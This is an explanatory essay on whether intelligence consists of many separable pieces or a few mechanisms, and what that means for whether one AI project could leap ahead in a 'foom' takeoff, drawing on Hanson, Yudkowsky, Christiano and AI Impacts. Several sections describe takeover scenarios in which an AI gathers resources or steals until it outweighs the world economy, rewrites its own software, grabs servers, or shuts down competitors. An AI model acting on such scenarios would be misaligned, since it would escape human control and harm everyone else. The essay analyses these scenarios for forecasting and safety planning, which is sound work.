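# Is intelligence many small pieces or a few large systems, and could one AI project leap ahead?

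## What does it mean to say that intelligence has many pieces or few?

Researchers who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what general intelligence consists of. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it is a large collection of abilities, each with its own machinery, so building a machine as capable as a person requires getting a great many things right, mostly one at a time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that it depends mainly on a few mechanisms, which interact so closely that improving one would raise performance on nearly everything. People care about this disagreement mainly because it affects forecasts. If a few mechanisms matter most, a single AI project might find a missing one and outrun the rest of the world, whereas if progress is a long list of small improvements, many developers will probably make them and no one will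 get very far ahead.

### Modules, architecture and content

A *module* is a part of a mind or a program that someone can improve, replace or lose without much effect on the other parts. The spelling checker in a word processor is one. A software company can double the size of the checker's dictionary, or delete the checker, and the program will print pages and set margins as before.

*Architecture* means the overall design of a system, including how it learns. *Content* means the knowledge and skills it holds. A woman who learns Portuguese adds content, but the general plan of her brain and the way her brain cells adjust to experience stay the same. In an artificial neural network (a program with many simple units whose connections change during training), the architecture is the arrangement of the units plus the rule for changing the connections. The content is stored in the connections'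 final strengths. People can also write content by hand, as the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's team did for decades in Cyc, a huge database of everyday facts.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) framed the whole dispute in terms of architecture. He asked how large and powerful the undiscovered insights are into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. He excluded the advantages of silicon chips and editable code because every competing team would have them.

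The line between architecture and content is harder to draw when systems learn for themselves. A network trained on enough sums may develop an internal procedure for carrying digits, which a programmer in 1985 would have written into the design. The procedure counts as content because the network learned it, even though it works like part of the architecture. An AI system described as "simple" can therefore have a short, plain design and extremely complicated content.

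### Toolboxes and engines

The parts of a system can be more or less separable. Tools in a toolbox are almost independent, because a better saw doesn't improve the hammer and a carpenter who loses the saw can still drive nails. The parts of an engine depend on each other much more. A mechanic who fits larger pistons also has to change the cylinders, and probably the fuel supply and the cooling, and without pistons the other parts do nothing useful. Most things fall somewhere in between. A car's tyres, for example, are almost as separable as tools, but its gearbox is less so.

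The engine also has hundreds of parts, so counting parts does little to settle the question. In this debate, "many pieces" means pieces that developers could improve separately, while "few" means that the pieces, however many there are, work so closely together that they improve or fail as a group.

Removing a part and improving it are two ways to test whether it is separable, and they can disagree. A petrol car won't start without its battery, which makes the battery look essential to everything the car does. But a battery twice as good won't make the car go faster, which makes the battery look isolated. Similarly, an injury that destroys a skill shows that the skill needed the injured brain region, but not whether a better version of that region would improve the skill.

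The upgrade is the more relevant check for forecasting, because a project gets ahead by making something better. Hanson argues this way in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), notes from a grant-making organisation that was then looking into the risks of advanced AI. He thought that a single mental task may draw on many modules, and that the more modules there are, the less the whole system gains from improving any one of them.

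### Parts, discoveries and suppliers

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating several questions as one. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* gathers four of them under a single heading: whether AI progress arrives in a few big chunks, whether intelligence is simple, whether people can understand its core, and whether anyone can specialise in intelligence itself. The last comes with a nice contrast. A company can specialise in cars, but nobody specialises in "cities", because a city is a name for a whole collection of separate technologies. (A car has thousands of parts too, which again shows how little the bare count settles.)

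For the purpose of asking whether one project could leap ahead, three questions need to stay apart:

- How many parts does a working mind have?
- How many discoveries does it take to build one?
- How many organisations supply the parts?

The 2016 conversation shows how the first two can differ. Open Philanthropy did not find it especially plausible that a handful of insights would directly make an AI better at many things. It found it more plausible that a handful of insights would let an AI *learn* very quickly how to get better at many things. A small set of learning algorithms might then produce a quite complicated system, so that a mind with many parts would have taken few discoveries. Hanson doubted this mainly because the brain seems to contain many modules with differing structures. But evidence about an adult brain can't settle how many discoveries a builder needs unless it also shows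 that the modules do not all grow out of some common learning process.

The third question has its own literature, mostly in economics. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report that describes advanced AI as a large set of services, such as translating, planning, testing and monitoring. Hanson (2019) was sympathetic in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, but he noted that Drexler was arguing about how tasks divide into services, often supplied by separate firms, while his own usual claim was about how innovation divides up.

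Drexler's critics doubted that the tasks would stay divided. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected a single integrated system to outperform the collection of services at most tasks, once someone could build it. Another critic, whom Hanson quotes, thought that many complex tasks do not split neatly, and that if many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them. Hanson answered with the standard economics of the firm, which holds that companies tend to make in-house whatever they must coordinate tightly with their core decisions, and that smaller firms tend to be more efficient otherwise. So the number of suppliers depends partly on how separable the work is, and partly on things unrelated to the structure of a mind, like contracts, regulation and taxes.

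A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, shows how far the answers can differ. It is trained by one method, or close to one. Its developer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the connections in a neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Later stages use examples of good answers and rewards for good results, but the basic procedure of adjusting the connections to improve a score stays much the same.

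The resulting model can translate, summarise, write computer code, fix grammar and answer questions about chemistry, though nobody wrote a separate part for translation or chemistry. By any reasonable count, it has thousands of skills. They may not be separate *modules*, because they share the same network, and we can't determine from a list of skills whether improving one would leave the others unchanged.

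Counting suppliers gives a different number again. OpenAI's model GPT-3 had one training method and thousands of skills, but at least five organisations contributed to it. OpenAI trained it in 2020 on Nvidia's chips, in a computing cluster that Microsoft provided. The network design descended from one that Google researchers had published in 2017, and much of the text came from the web archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit.

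A mind with many parts does not have to be built by many groups. Cyc, for example, contains an immense number of small pieces of content that people wrote by hand, and a single project did nearly all of that work.

### Lumpiness and takeoff

*Lumpiness* is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Bergal (2019), writing for the research group AI Impacts after an interview with Hanson, described it as the question of whether AI will progress through a few big improvements or a steady series of small ones. For example, a program could become a hundred times faster over ten years through two tenfold gains or through about 48 gains of 10 per cent each. Progress would be lumpier in the first case.

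By 2008, Hanson was already applying the idea to competition between firms. His list of factors from that year, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, has an entry for "lumpy design", which means that the more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more competing products will differ in quality. The term has never had a precise threshold, and the wiki page *Lumpiness* includes the complaint that it isn't clear how uneven a distribution has to be to count as lumpy.

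Lumpy progress and sudden results are different things, and either can occur without the other. *Lumpiness* describes a case in which developers need many small insights, most of which barely improve the system, until one of them carries it over a threshold and it suddenly gets much better. Similarly, a bridge with a hundred equal spans carries no traffic across until the last one is in place. *Secret sauce for intelligence* raises the possibility that researchers find the one great idea early, when computers are too slow to run it cheaply. Performance would then climb gradually as hardware improved.

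*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length vary widely. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected it to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where the measuring starts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which world economic output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. It now doubles about every 25 years.

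A *local takeoff*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky call "foom", is one in which a single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario, from a book in which he argues that it is unlikely. A small team with one AI system and tiny resources by world standards finds a big innovation in the system's architecture. This helps the team and the machine quickly find several related innovations, and soon the system is better at innovating, or at stealing, than everyone else combined. It uses this advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy. The whole process takes days to months. *Foom Debate, Again* gives Hanson's even more compressed version of the view he opposes, in which a cheap machine in a basement reaches that point over a weekend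 without anyone noticing.

In a *distributed takeoff*, many projects advance together and none gains a decisive lead. The spread of farming, as Hanson described it to Open Philanthropy, is a fair historical example. The first farmers gained a significant advantage, but other groups could copy them or trade with them fairly quickly. In *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 paper on the subject, Yudkowsky similarly contrasts a "local" foom, in one project, with a "global" one that involves the whole economy.

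A takeoff can be fast without being local. Hanson did not find it implausible in principle that growth rates might rise rapidly and massively in the near future, but he thought it very unlikely that a single superintelligent AI would cause this.

### The debate since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky first debated this between June and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. In 2011 they debated it live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, where the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Yudkowsky set out his case in full in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and the same year a book collected the whole exchange. Hanson returned to the subject in a 2016 post on how general AI software might differ from other software, a 2018 proposal to look for lumpiness in the citations of AI papers, and his 2019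 reply to Drexler. By the end of 2021 there were general-purpose language models such as GPT-3 to argue about, and Yudkowsky was debating the question again, this time with Christiano, who had taken over and extended some of Hanson's arguments.

### What someone preparing for advanced AI would do differently

The Astral Codex Ten essay on that later argument explains the practical stakes. In a slow takeoff, people see what is coming and can test systems somewhat below human level and bring governments in. But nobody is in charge, and the outcome depends on the usual muddle of politics and competition. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, and researchers must work out how to make an AI do what its makers intend before they have a dangerous one to experiment on. But whoever builds the first such system has complete control of the process and might use that control well.

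The essay treats speed and concentration as going together here, which is reasonable for Yudkowsky's scenario but doesn't fit Hanson's. A takeoff that was both fast and distributed would give little warning and leave no single project to supervise. A safety plan that relied on getting one leading system right wouldn't help with the others.

Two common worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, are that one party will gain a decisive strategic advantage and that everything depends on a single moment of deployment. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, both arguably require a large jump in progress, so the case for planning around them is only as strong as the case for expecting such a jump. AI Impacts found the arguments for expecting one uncompelling, "but not decisively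 so".

Some disagreements about preparation have a different source. In 2019 Hanson thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Bergal attributed much of Hanson's disagreement with AI risk researchers on this point to his expectation that human-level AI was a century or more away.

When the number of pieces matters, it can reverse the policy advice. For people who fear very large AI firms, Hanson recommended removing whatever favours size, such as patent pools, taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them, and the fixed costs of complying with regulation. Someone who expects a local takeoff will probably want the strictest possible rules on the few leading projects, but strict rules add fixed costs, which large firms bear more easily than small ones.

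## Why would the number of pieces decide whether one project can leap ahead?

The number of pieces is only one step in the argument for a local takeoff. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson boils his opponents' view down to one belief. They think there is a very powerful set of ideas about AI architecture that nobody has found yet, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. Spelled out, with the parts he leaves implicit, the argument has five premises:

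- A few large advances remain for someone to find.
- One team finds such an advance well before anyone else.
- That team keeps it secret.
- The advance raises ability across the board, not just at one task.
- Rivals can't catch up before the lead becomes decisive.

### What happens if a premise is false

If no large advances remain, a project can still get ahead by spending more or hiring better people, but not by having one brilliant idea. Researchers may already have the main ideas, or there may never have been any big ones, only many small improvements.

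Several teams may reach a large advance at the same time, as has happened fairly often in the history of invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. According to Hanson, people who expect a leap often assume that a few geniuses produce most basic research, that most economic progress comes from basic research, and that society badly underfunds innovation. Those assumptions make it easier to believe that one small group could find something everyone else had missed.

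If the secret gets out, rivals copy the advance and the whole field moves forward together. The world may change just as quickly, but the takeoff is distributed across many projects. Having more pieces makes an advance harder to hide but also harder to copy. Only a few people need to know a single big idea, but any of them can give it away in one conversation. A rival who wants to copy a thousand small improvements has to get hold of all of them.

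If the advance helps with only one task, the team might have the world's best translation program. It can make a lot of money from the program, but it still depends on the rest of the world for everything else. The argument doesn't strictly need an advance that helps with many tasks, because in Hanson's description the AI only needs to beat everyone else at stealing resources or at innovating. But innovating in AI means writing code, doing mathematics, planning experiments and judging the results, so an AI that was far better at it would probably need better general abilities.

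And if rivals do catch up in time, the leader has a good year and then some competition.

The number of pieces bears most directly on whether large advances remain and whether any of them could raise ability across the board.

### Adding up the parts

If a system's ability is the sum of 1,000 equal parts, each worth 1 point, a team that doubles one part raises the total from 1,000 to 1,001, a gain of 0.1 per cent. If the same total comes from only 5 parts, worth 200 points each, doubling one raises it to 1,200, a gain of 20 per cent. If a common factor multiplies every part, doubling it raises the total to 2,000, a gain of 100 per cent.

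The difference matters more once teams compete. Suppose a hundred equally good teams are working on the 1,000-part system, and each of the next 1,000 discoveries will double a different part. An average team makes 10 discoveries, and the luckiest makes perhaps 18. If the luckiest team hides its 18 and reads everyone else's published work, it ends up with 2,000 points while the others have 1,982, a lead of 0.9 per cent.

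If a single discovery that doubled the common factor replaced the 1,000 small ones, total progress and each team's average contribution would stay the same. But whichever team made it would be 100 per cent ahead of all the others that day. Luck averages out over a thousand small discoveries, which is probably the best reason to expect small leads if progress consists of many small improvements.

But the common factor adds 100 per cent whether it multiplies 5 parts or 5 million. So even if a mind has an enormous number of parts, one project could still leap ahead if it found something that acts on all of them at once, as a better method of learning might.

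Having few pieces doesn't guarantee a leap either. AI Impacts considered the extreme case in which intelligence comes down to one algorithm. If nobody has found it yet, progress might jump when someone does. But some people suspect that researchers already have it in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). Further progress would then depend mostly on hardware and would normally be gradual. AI Impacts also pointed out that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps in technology have been rare.

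Computing power can limit the value of a secret in another way. An idea that makes training twice as efficient is worth about as much as twice the chips, so a rival with a big enough budget can catch up by buying chips, without learning the idea. But nobody could buy enough chips to match an idea worth a millionfold increase in computing power.

### When the weakest part sets the limit

A system may be only as good as its weakest part, rather than the sum of its parts. Suppose 999 of its 1,000 parts are at level 100 and the last is at level 10. The whole system then performs at level 10, and doubling any of the 999 good parts does nothing. But a team that raises the weak part to 100 improves the system tenfold, even though that part is only a thousandth of the whole. If the part had been missing, adding it at level 100 would have taken the system from not working to working at level 100.

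As with the unfinished bridge, many small pieces can still produce a sudden result, but the jump stops at 100. All the other parts now set the limit, so the team has to improve all 1,000 to reach 101. Adding the missing part immediately gives the team the benefit of work that people have already done, but it gives no further help unless the improved system is much better at improving itself.

AI Impacts describes a similar idea, which it calls "uneven skills". To replace a person at a job, a machine needs a minimum level of every ability the job requires. By the time its worst ability reaches that level, it may be far better than people at others. A self-driving car that is safe enough for all roads and weather might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common.

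AI Impacts answers that people can often supply the missing part themselves. Drivers already let computers find the route, so they got better navigation without waiting for a computer that could steer. This spreads the improvement out over time. It doesn't always work, because a human driver can't use the very fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

Most technologies seem to behave more like the sum of their parts than like their weakest part. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that a technology usually consists of many smaller inventions. Each may go quite abruptly from not working to working, but engineers can usually leave a few out and still get a fairly good result. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The arquebus, a 15th-century gun, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less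 accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed, and overall progress looked roughly continuous.

The essay gives two exceptions. The first is technologies that don't work at all until every piece is in place. Its clearest example is the nuclear weapon, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. The second is neglected fields. The Wright brothers quickly made several advances in a row (testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel, building a light enough engine, working out how to control the aircraft) partly because so few other people were trying. According to the essay, neglect isn't a reason to expect a jump in AI, because anyone who thinks advanced AI is possible also expects it to be hugely valuable. The remaining question is whether general intelligence, like a nuclear weapon, needs every piece in place before it works at all.

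Christiano expects few missing parts for an economic reason. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates it with a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. But a company that cared about profit would have done this years earlier. Christiano expects AI developers to care about profit, and so to make any trivial change that would make their product ten times better. In the toy model, everyone would work on the part at level 10, so it would never fall so far behind.

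This seems right for weaknesses that developers can see and know how to fix, but it is less reassuring about those they can't fix or haven't recognised.

AI Impacts argues that a technology can jump in performance without jumping in value for money. Suppose that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reached only 100 would then be willing to pay almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. Buyers would see a big jump in speed, but not in value for money, because the better gun would also cost far more. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since their arrival brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also fits guns better than software, because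 a software developer pays for a discovery once and can then copy the program for almost nothing.

A small missing part and a large final discovery can produce the same jump on a graph, but they affect rivals differently. A large discovery, such as a learning method that doubles every ability, would also have improved the systems of ten years earlier, while a missing part would not have helped them because their other parts were too weak. Rivals whose other 999 parts are just as good have only one small thing left to find, and they know from the leader's success that it exists. So a missing part gives a lasting lead only if rivals are also behind in other ways, or if events move too fast for them to recover from even a short delay. Strong rivals might need years to reconstruct a large discovery.

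### Slightly worse versions first

The best-known argument against a sudden leap is not about the number of pieces. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would itself transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better version would.

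If Christiano is right, when one project gets there first, its competitors and everyone trying to stop it from stealing their resources will have AI systems that are nearly as good. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expects developers to be already using an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is one that is great at it.

The toy models show where someone might disagree with him. A "slightly worse" system could be one that performs slightly worse or one that lacks a single part. In the model that adds up 1,000 parts, these are the same, because a system missing one part loses 0.1 per cent of its ability. But in the model where the weakest part sets the limit, a system missing one part doesn't work. So someone could accept that many projects will have 999 of the parts a year early and still deny that this will change the world.

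This is roughly Yudkowsky's position in the Astral Codex Ten essay, which compares AI to a nuclear bomb. A country goes from having no bomb to having one at a particular moment, with no slightly worse bomb first as a warning. Christiano has to answer that people trying to build something useful will find versions that work without all the parts, as gunsmiths did. He isn't certain, and the essay reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

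Smooth progress can also look sudden to the public. The essay gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A third-tier journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes a few years later, when it goes from 66 to 200. But this would not by itself put one project ahead of the others. If rival developers were on the same curve a few months behind, the change would astonish everyone else but leave the developers about as close together as before.

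### Yudkowsky's two extremes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) began his discussion of local takeoffs by asking why no country has leapt ahead of the rest. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge should pull further ahead every year. His answer was that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3, because China could easily adopt what other countries had already worked out. But human ancestors did pull steadily away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to the chimpanzees.

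He then described two scenarios, one extremely local and the other extremely global.

| | Local extreme | Global extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between AIs | Designs differ so much that an AI can relearn a lesson from data more easily than it can take it from another AI | Designs are similar enough for AIs to trade knowledge, code and better algorithms freely |
| Secrecy | Leading projects do not publish most of their research | Selling an innovation widely pays better than using it alone, so few stay secret |
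| Number of projects | Few leading projects | Very many |
| Source of the takeoff | One project makes a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has | The world economy of AIs, together with published research, drives nearly all improvement |
| Growth in size | A clean design runs on more and more hardware and still pursues one set of goals | Poor internal communication forces large AIs to split into pieces with separate goals |
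| Size of leads | Ability rises very steeply near the end, and a seven-day lead becomes a technological gulf | Leads stay small, and nobody solves 90 per cent of a problem before someone else has solved 88 |
| Treatment of laggards | The leader can shut down or restrict its competitors | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge, and leaders don't absorb or destroy them |
| Result | One power in charge | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

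The number of pieces matters directly only in the row about the source of the takeoff. The other rows concern secrecy, trade, hardware and the behaviour of competitors. Yudkowsky noted that the rows might not go together, so the real outcome could be a mixture, such as a few secretive projects with nearly identical designs.

Yudkowsky also argued that sufficiently high returns produce a single winner almost regardless of other conditions. His example, which he called too extreme to be plausible even to him, was a simple trick that gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) within five seconds. The number of rivals would hardly matter, because the runner-up would be very unlikely to find the same trick in the same five seconds. The finder would also have no reason to sell the trick, even for a billion dollars, since it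 could gain far more by staying quiet until the five seconds were up. The only exception he allowed was the possibility that very large minds must break up into quarrelling parts.

He leaned towards the local scenario, mostly because he expected the returns to be that large. The variety of AI designs in 2013 also influenced him, though less. He respected Hanson's argument that successful techniques would reduce this variety, and he had seen open-source chess programs improve faster because their authors shared algorithms. For these reasons he considered the global scenario "not completely unthinkable". AI designs have since become much more alike, and nearly all the leading language models descend from the same Google design as GPT-3. But a developer still can't simply take a skill from one company's model and put it into another's.

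A global takeoff might not include humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that new algorithms can't easily be copied into a human brain. AIs might trade improvements with one another while humans fell behind, like the citizens of a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

### What a head start is worth

Yudkowsky described returns with a quantity borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, it stands loosely for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter and so on, for a total of 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10, and if it is 0.99, the total is 100. If *k* is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last until something outside the model stops the growth.

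The delay between improvements matters too. In the first artificial reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the fast neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction for AI, though he wasn't arguing that minds behave like uranium. An AI that needs a new chip factory before it can improve has to wait years, whereas one that can rewrite its own software or get access to more servers can improve again almost at once.

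Having many pieces makes growth smoother but not necessarily slower. In the 1,000-part sum, an AI that doubled one part a day would take almost three years to double its total ability, while an AI that doubled all 1,000 parts in a day would take one day.

The speed of growth determines what a head start is worth. If two projects are on the same curve, *L* days apart, and ability doubles every *T* days, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*T*. For a seven-day lead, this gives:

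| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.05 per cent |
| 120 days | 4 per cent |
| 7 days | A factor of 2 |
| 1 day | A factor of 128 |

A 4 per cent advantage would be hard to measure. A 128-fold advantage might be enough to shut a competitor down, as in Yudkowsky's local scenario, but it wouldn't automatically beat the rest of the world. If a project began with a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity and grew 128-fold while everyone else stood still, it would still have only a little over 1 per cent. It would have to keep doubling daily for another six or seven days to match the rest of the world.

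The table assumes that the projects stay seven days apart as growth speeds up, which holds if each project's growth depends only on the ability of its own AI. The leader enters the fast period a week before the runner-up, and during that week its lead grows from 4 per cent to a factor of 128.

But suppose growth speeds up for everyone on the same day, because all the projects use the same published research, the same chips and one another's AI services. Both projects then go from doubling every 120 days to doubling every day, and the leader stays 4 per cent ahead. Its lead in time shrinks from seven days to 84 minutes.

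## What are the arguments on each side?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect machine minds to make the economy grow much faster. They disagree mostly about what AI developers still have to discover.

### Hanson's city

Hanson made his case most vividly in a 2010 post about New York, included in his book with Yudkowsky. In 2002 the land in and around the city, an area about 52 miles square, was worth $5.5 trillion, not counting buildings. Hanson put this at over 30 per cent of land value in the developed world (the figures he cites give about 27). The value comes mainly from how people have organised the place, since they pay to be in New York because of who else is there. Anyone who could organise another patch of land equally well could sell it for trillions.

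Hanson then imagined some very clever people finding a deep mathematical theory of cities. They use it to design a far better city, spend the profits on better theories, and end up with a war machine that conquers everyone else. Nobody worries about this, because nobody believes in such a theory. The organisation of New York dates largely from the days of horses and typewriters, and no one really understands why it works so well. A city improves when people get many details right, and Hanson thinks the same is true of a mind.

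Hanson described minds as full of parts that depend on one another intricately, like the citizens of a city. This sounds more like one integrated system than a collection of separate tools, but he concluded from it that progress has to be gradual. When thousands of parts have adapted to one another, no designer knows enough to redesign them all at once, so most of the changes that work are small.

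In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson generalised the point. Many fields have good general theories that still leave most of the details unpredictable. There is probably no general way to break every code, for example, so codebreakers have to know a lot about specific codes. Finance theory can describe the overall spread of future returns, but it can't easily predict the price of one share, since anyone with an easy method would already be using it. Hanson thought the same was true of intelligence. In his view, people are clever because their brains contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and use many of them on each task. The way the tools fit together matters somewhat, but having more and better tools matters more.

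A reader objected that Hanson's examples mix thermodynamics, which sets a fixed limit on what anyone can predict, with markets, which change as soon as people learn to predict them. It isn't obvious that intelligence resembles either.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a world full of detail doesn't require a mind with a detailed design. A codebreaker and a gardener know very different things, but they learned them with the same kind of brain. Hanson therefore also needs evidence that better ways of learning are hard to find.

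In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Robin Hanson gave several reasons to think intelligence consists of many small pieces. Research on innovation suggests that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones, and he argued that nothing has a wider scope than intelligence, which covers every mental task. He also reported that older AI researchers tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of previous ones. He thought most of the field's successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He cited Watson, the IBM program that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a recent success that combined many small contributions.

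The passage from Hanson's *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces has 15 such reasons in a single paragraph. One that gets little attention is that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. If that's right, an AI somewhat smarter than its rivals would do somewhat better research, but it wouldn't leap far ahead of them. But Hanson argues for very few of the claims in the passage. One reader complained that the works he cites support his claims much less strongly than his wording suggests. Muehlhauser agreed, though he rates Hanson among the best-informed critics of local takeoff.

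### Yudkowsky's few algorithms

Yudkowsky starts by noting that people can design cars and prove theorems about prime numbers, although natural selection favoured their ancestors for other skills, such as chipping a good hand axe or guessing what a rival was planning. The human brain has regions for vision and for coordinating movement, but none for car design.

So designing a car must break down into smaller problems that the brain could already solve. They might include picturing an object that doesn't exist yet, or keeping the goal in mind while working on one step. Those problems must also come up in making axes, or evolution would not have equipped anyone to solve them. If a few algorithms solve these problems in every field, a programmer who improved one would make an AI better at designing cars, proving theorems and making axes at once.

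For the same reason, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-like ability in just one difficult job. He compared such a machine to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A chess computer could beat people by playing in an inhuman way, he argued, but a machine that did biology research as well as a person would also be able to learn many other jobs. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights separated AI from that kind of mind, and that perhaps only one or two of them were really important.

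One good objection to the argument about shared problems is that people were bound to find older parts of the brain handling new tasks. Theorem proving is too recent to have its own brain region, so if people can do it, they must be reusing something older, and tasks that brains are hopeless at don't appear on a list of human achievements. Hanson points out that people are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors. A two-pound calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers better than almost anyone.

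The other objection is that shared parts may still be numerous. A carpenter can make a wardrobe with thirty tools, none of them specific to wardrobes. Hanson thinks that each mental task uses many modules, which would explain the missing car-design region just as well. If every task draws equally on 200 shared modules, making one of them 50 per cent better improves every task by 0.25 per cent. If every task draws equally on 5, the gain is 10 per cent. Both men can accept that the parts are shared and still disagree about whether the number is closer to 5 or 200.

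### Tools that improve tools

Yudkowsky's other main argument is about feedback. He divided human progress into five levels: the process that builds brains, the brain's own algorithms, methods such as science, knowledge such as the law of gravity, and specific problems such as building a bridge. People have made great progress on the last three, but the brain's algorithms have stayed roughly the same.

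An AI might not have this restriction. Suppose that someone asks it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install the answer and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. If an investor spends the interest on a bond, total earnings grow in a straight line:

*y* = *mt*

If the investor puts the interest back into more bonds, the rate of growth depends on how much there already is:

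d*y*/d*t* = *my*

An amount that starts at 1 and always grows at *m* times its current size reaches *e* to the power *mt* after time *t*. On a $100 bond that pays 10 per cent a year, an investor who doesn't reinvest the interest earns $300 over thirty years, while one who reinvests it once a year earns $1,645. Yudkowsky used the equation to explain why he didn't expect the future to continue past trends. He didn't think anyone could forecast a self-improving AI with an equation like this.

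Hanson had already given an example of people trying something similar. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart realised that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build even better ones. His team invented the mouse and built a working system of linked documents decades before the web. In 1968 he demonstrated these, along with video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals. Despite this large head start, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

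Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop of using tools to build better tools was too weak, because a mouse can make an inventor faster but doesn't change the brain algorithms that do the inventing.

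Yudkowsky seems right that the two cases differ, but feedback doesn't show how many pieces intelligence has. In the bond equation, growth compounds because of feedback, and the number of pieces can affect *m*.

### The exchange in 2011

At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered. The table below gives Hanson's summary of them and his replies. The two reasons about chimpanzees share a row.

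| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others | Brain chemistry, choice of partners, or abilities that support one another could explain this without any special architecture |
| People make many systematic errors in reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will reduce errors without a new design |
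| Humans dominate chimpanzees, which can't do science | Culture gave humans their advantage |
| The invention of science sped up progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, not different brains |
| Researchers who aim at AGI work on architecture and share little content | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

Science is a method that people can apply to chemistry, medicine or farming, so it works rather like the common factor that multiplies every part. Hanson explains why science appeared when it did, but that doesn't make science any less general. However, science works by publication, so its benefits went to everyone who could read. That makes it a poor model for an advance that one team keeps to itself.

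### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revealed AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned from games between human experts and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned without human games. It played against itself to learn which moves tended to win, and searched ahead to choose its next move. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version yet while running on only four of Google's specialised chips.

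In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. People had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go openings and tactics, and the program got better when its makers threw all of it away. He summed up his view as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." As he understood Hanson, this kind of accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent any AI from advancing quickly across many fields.

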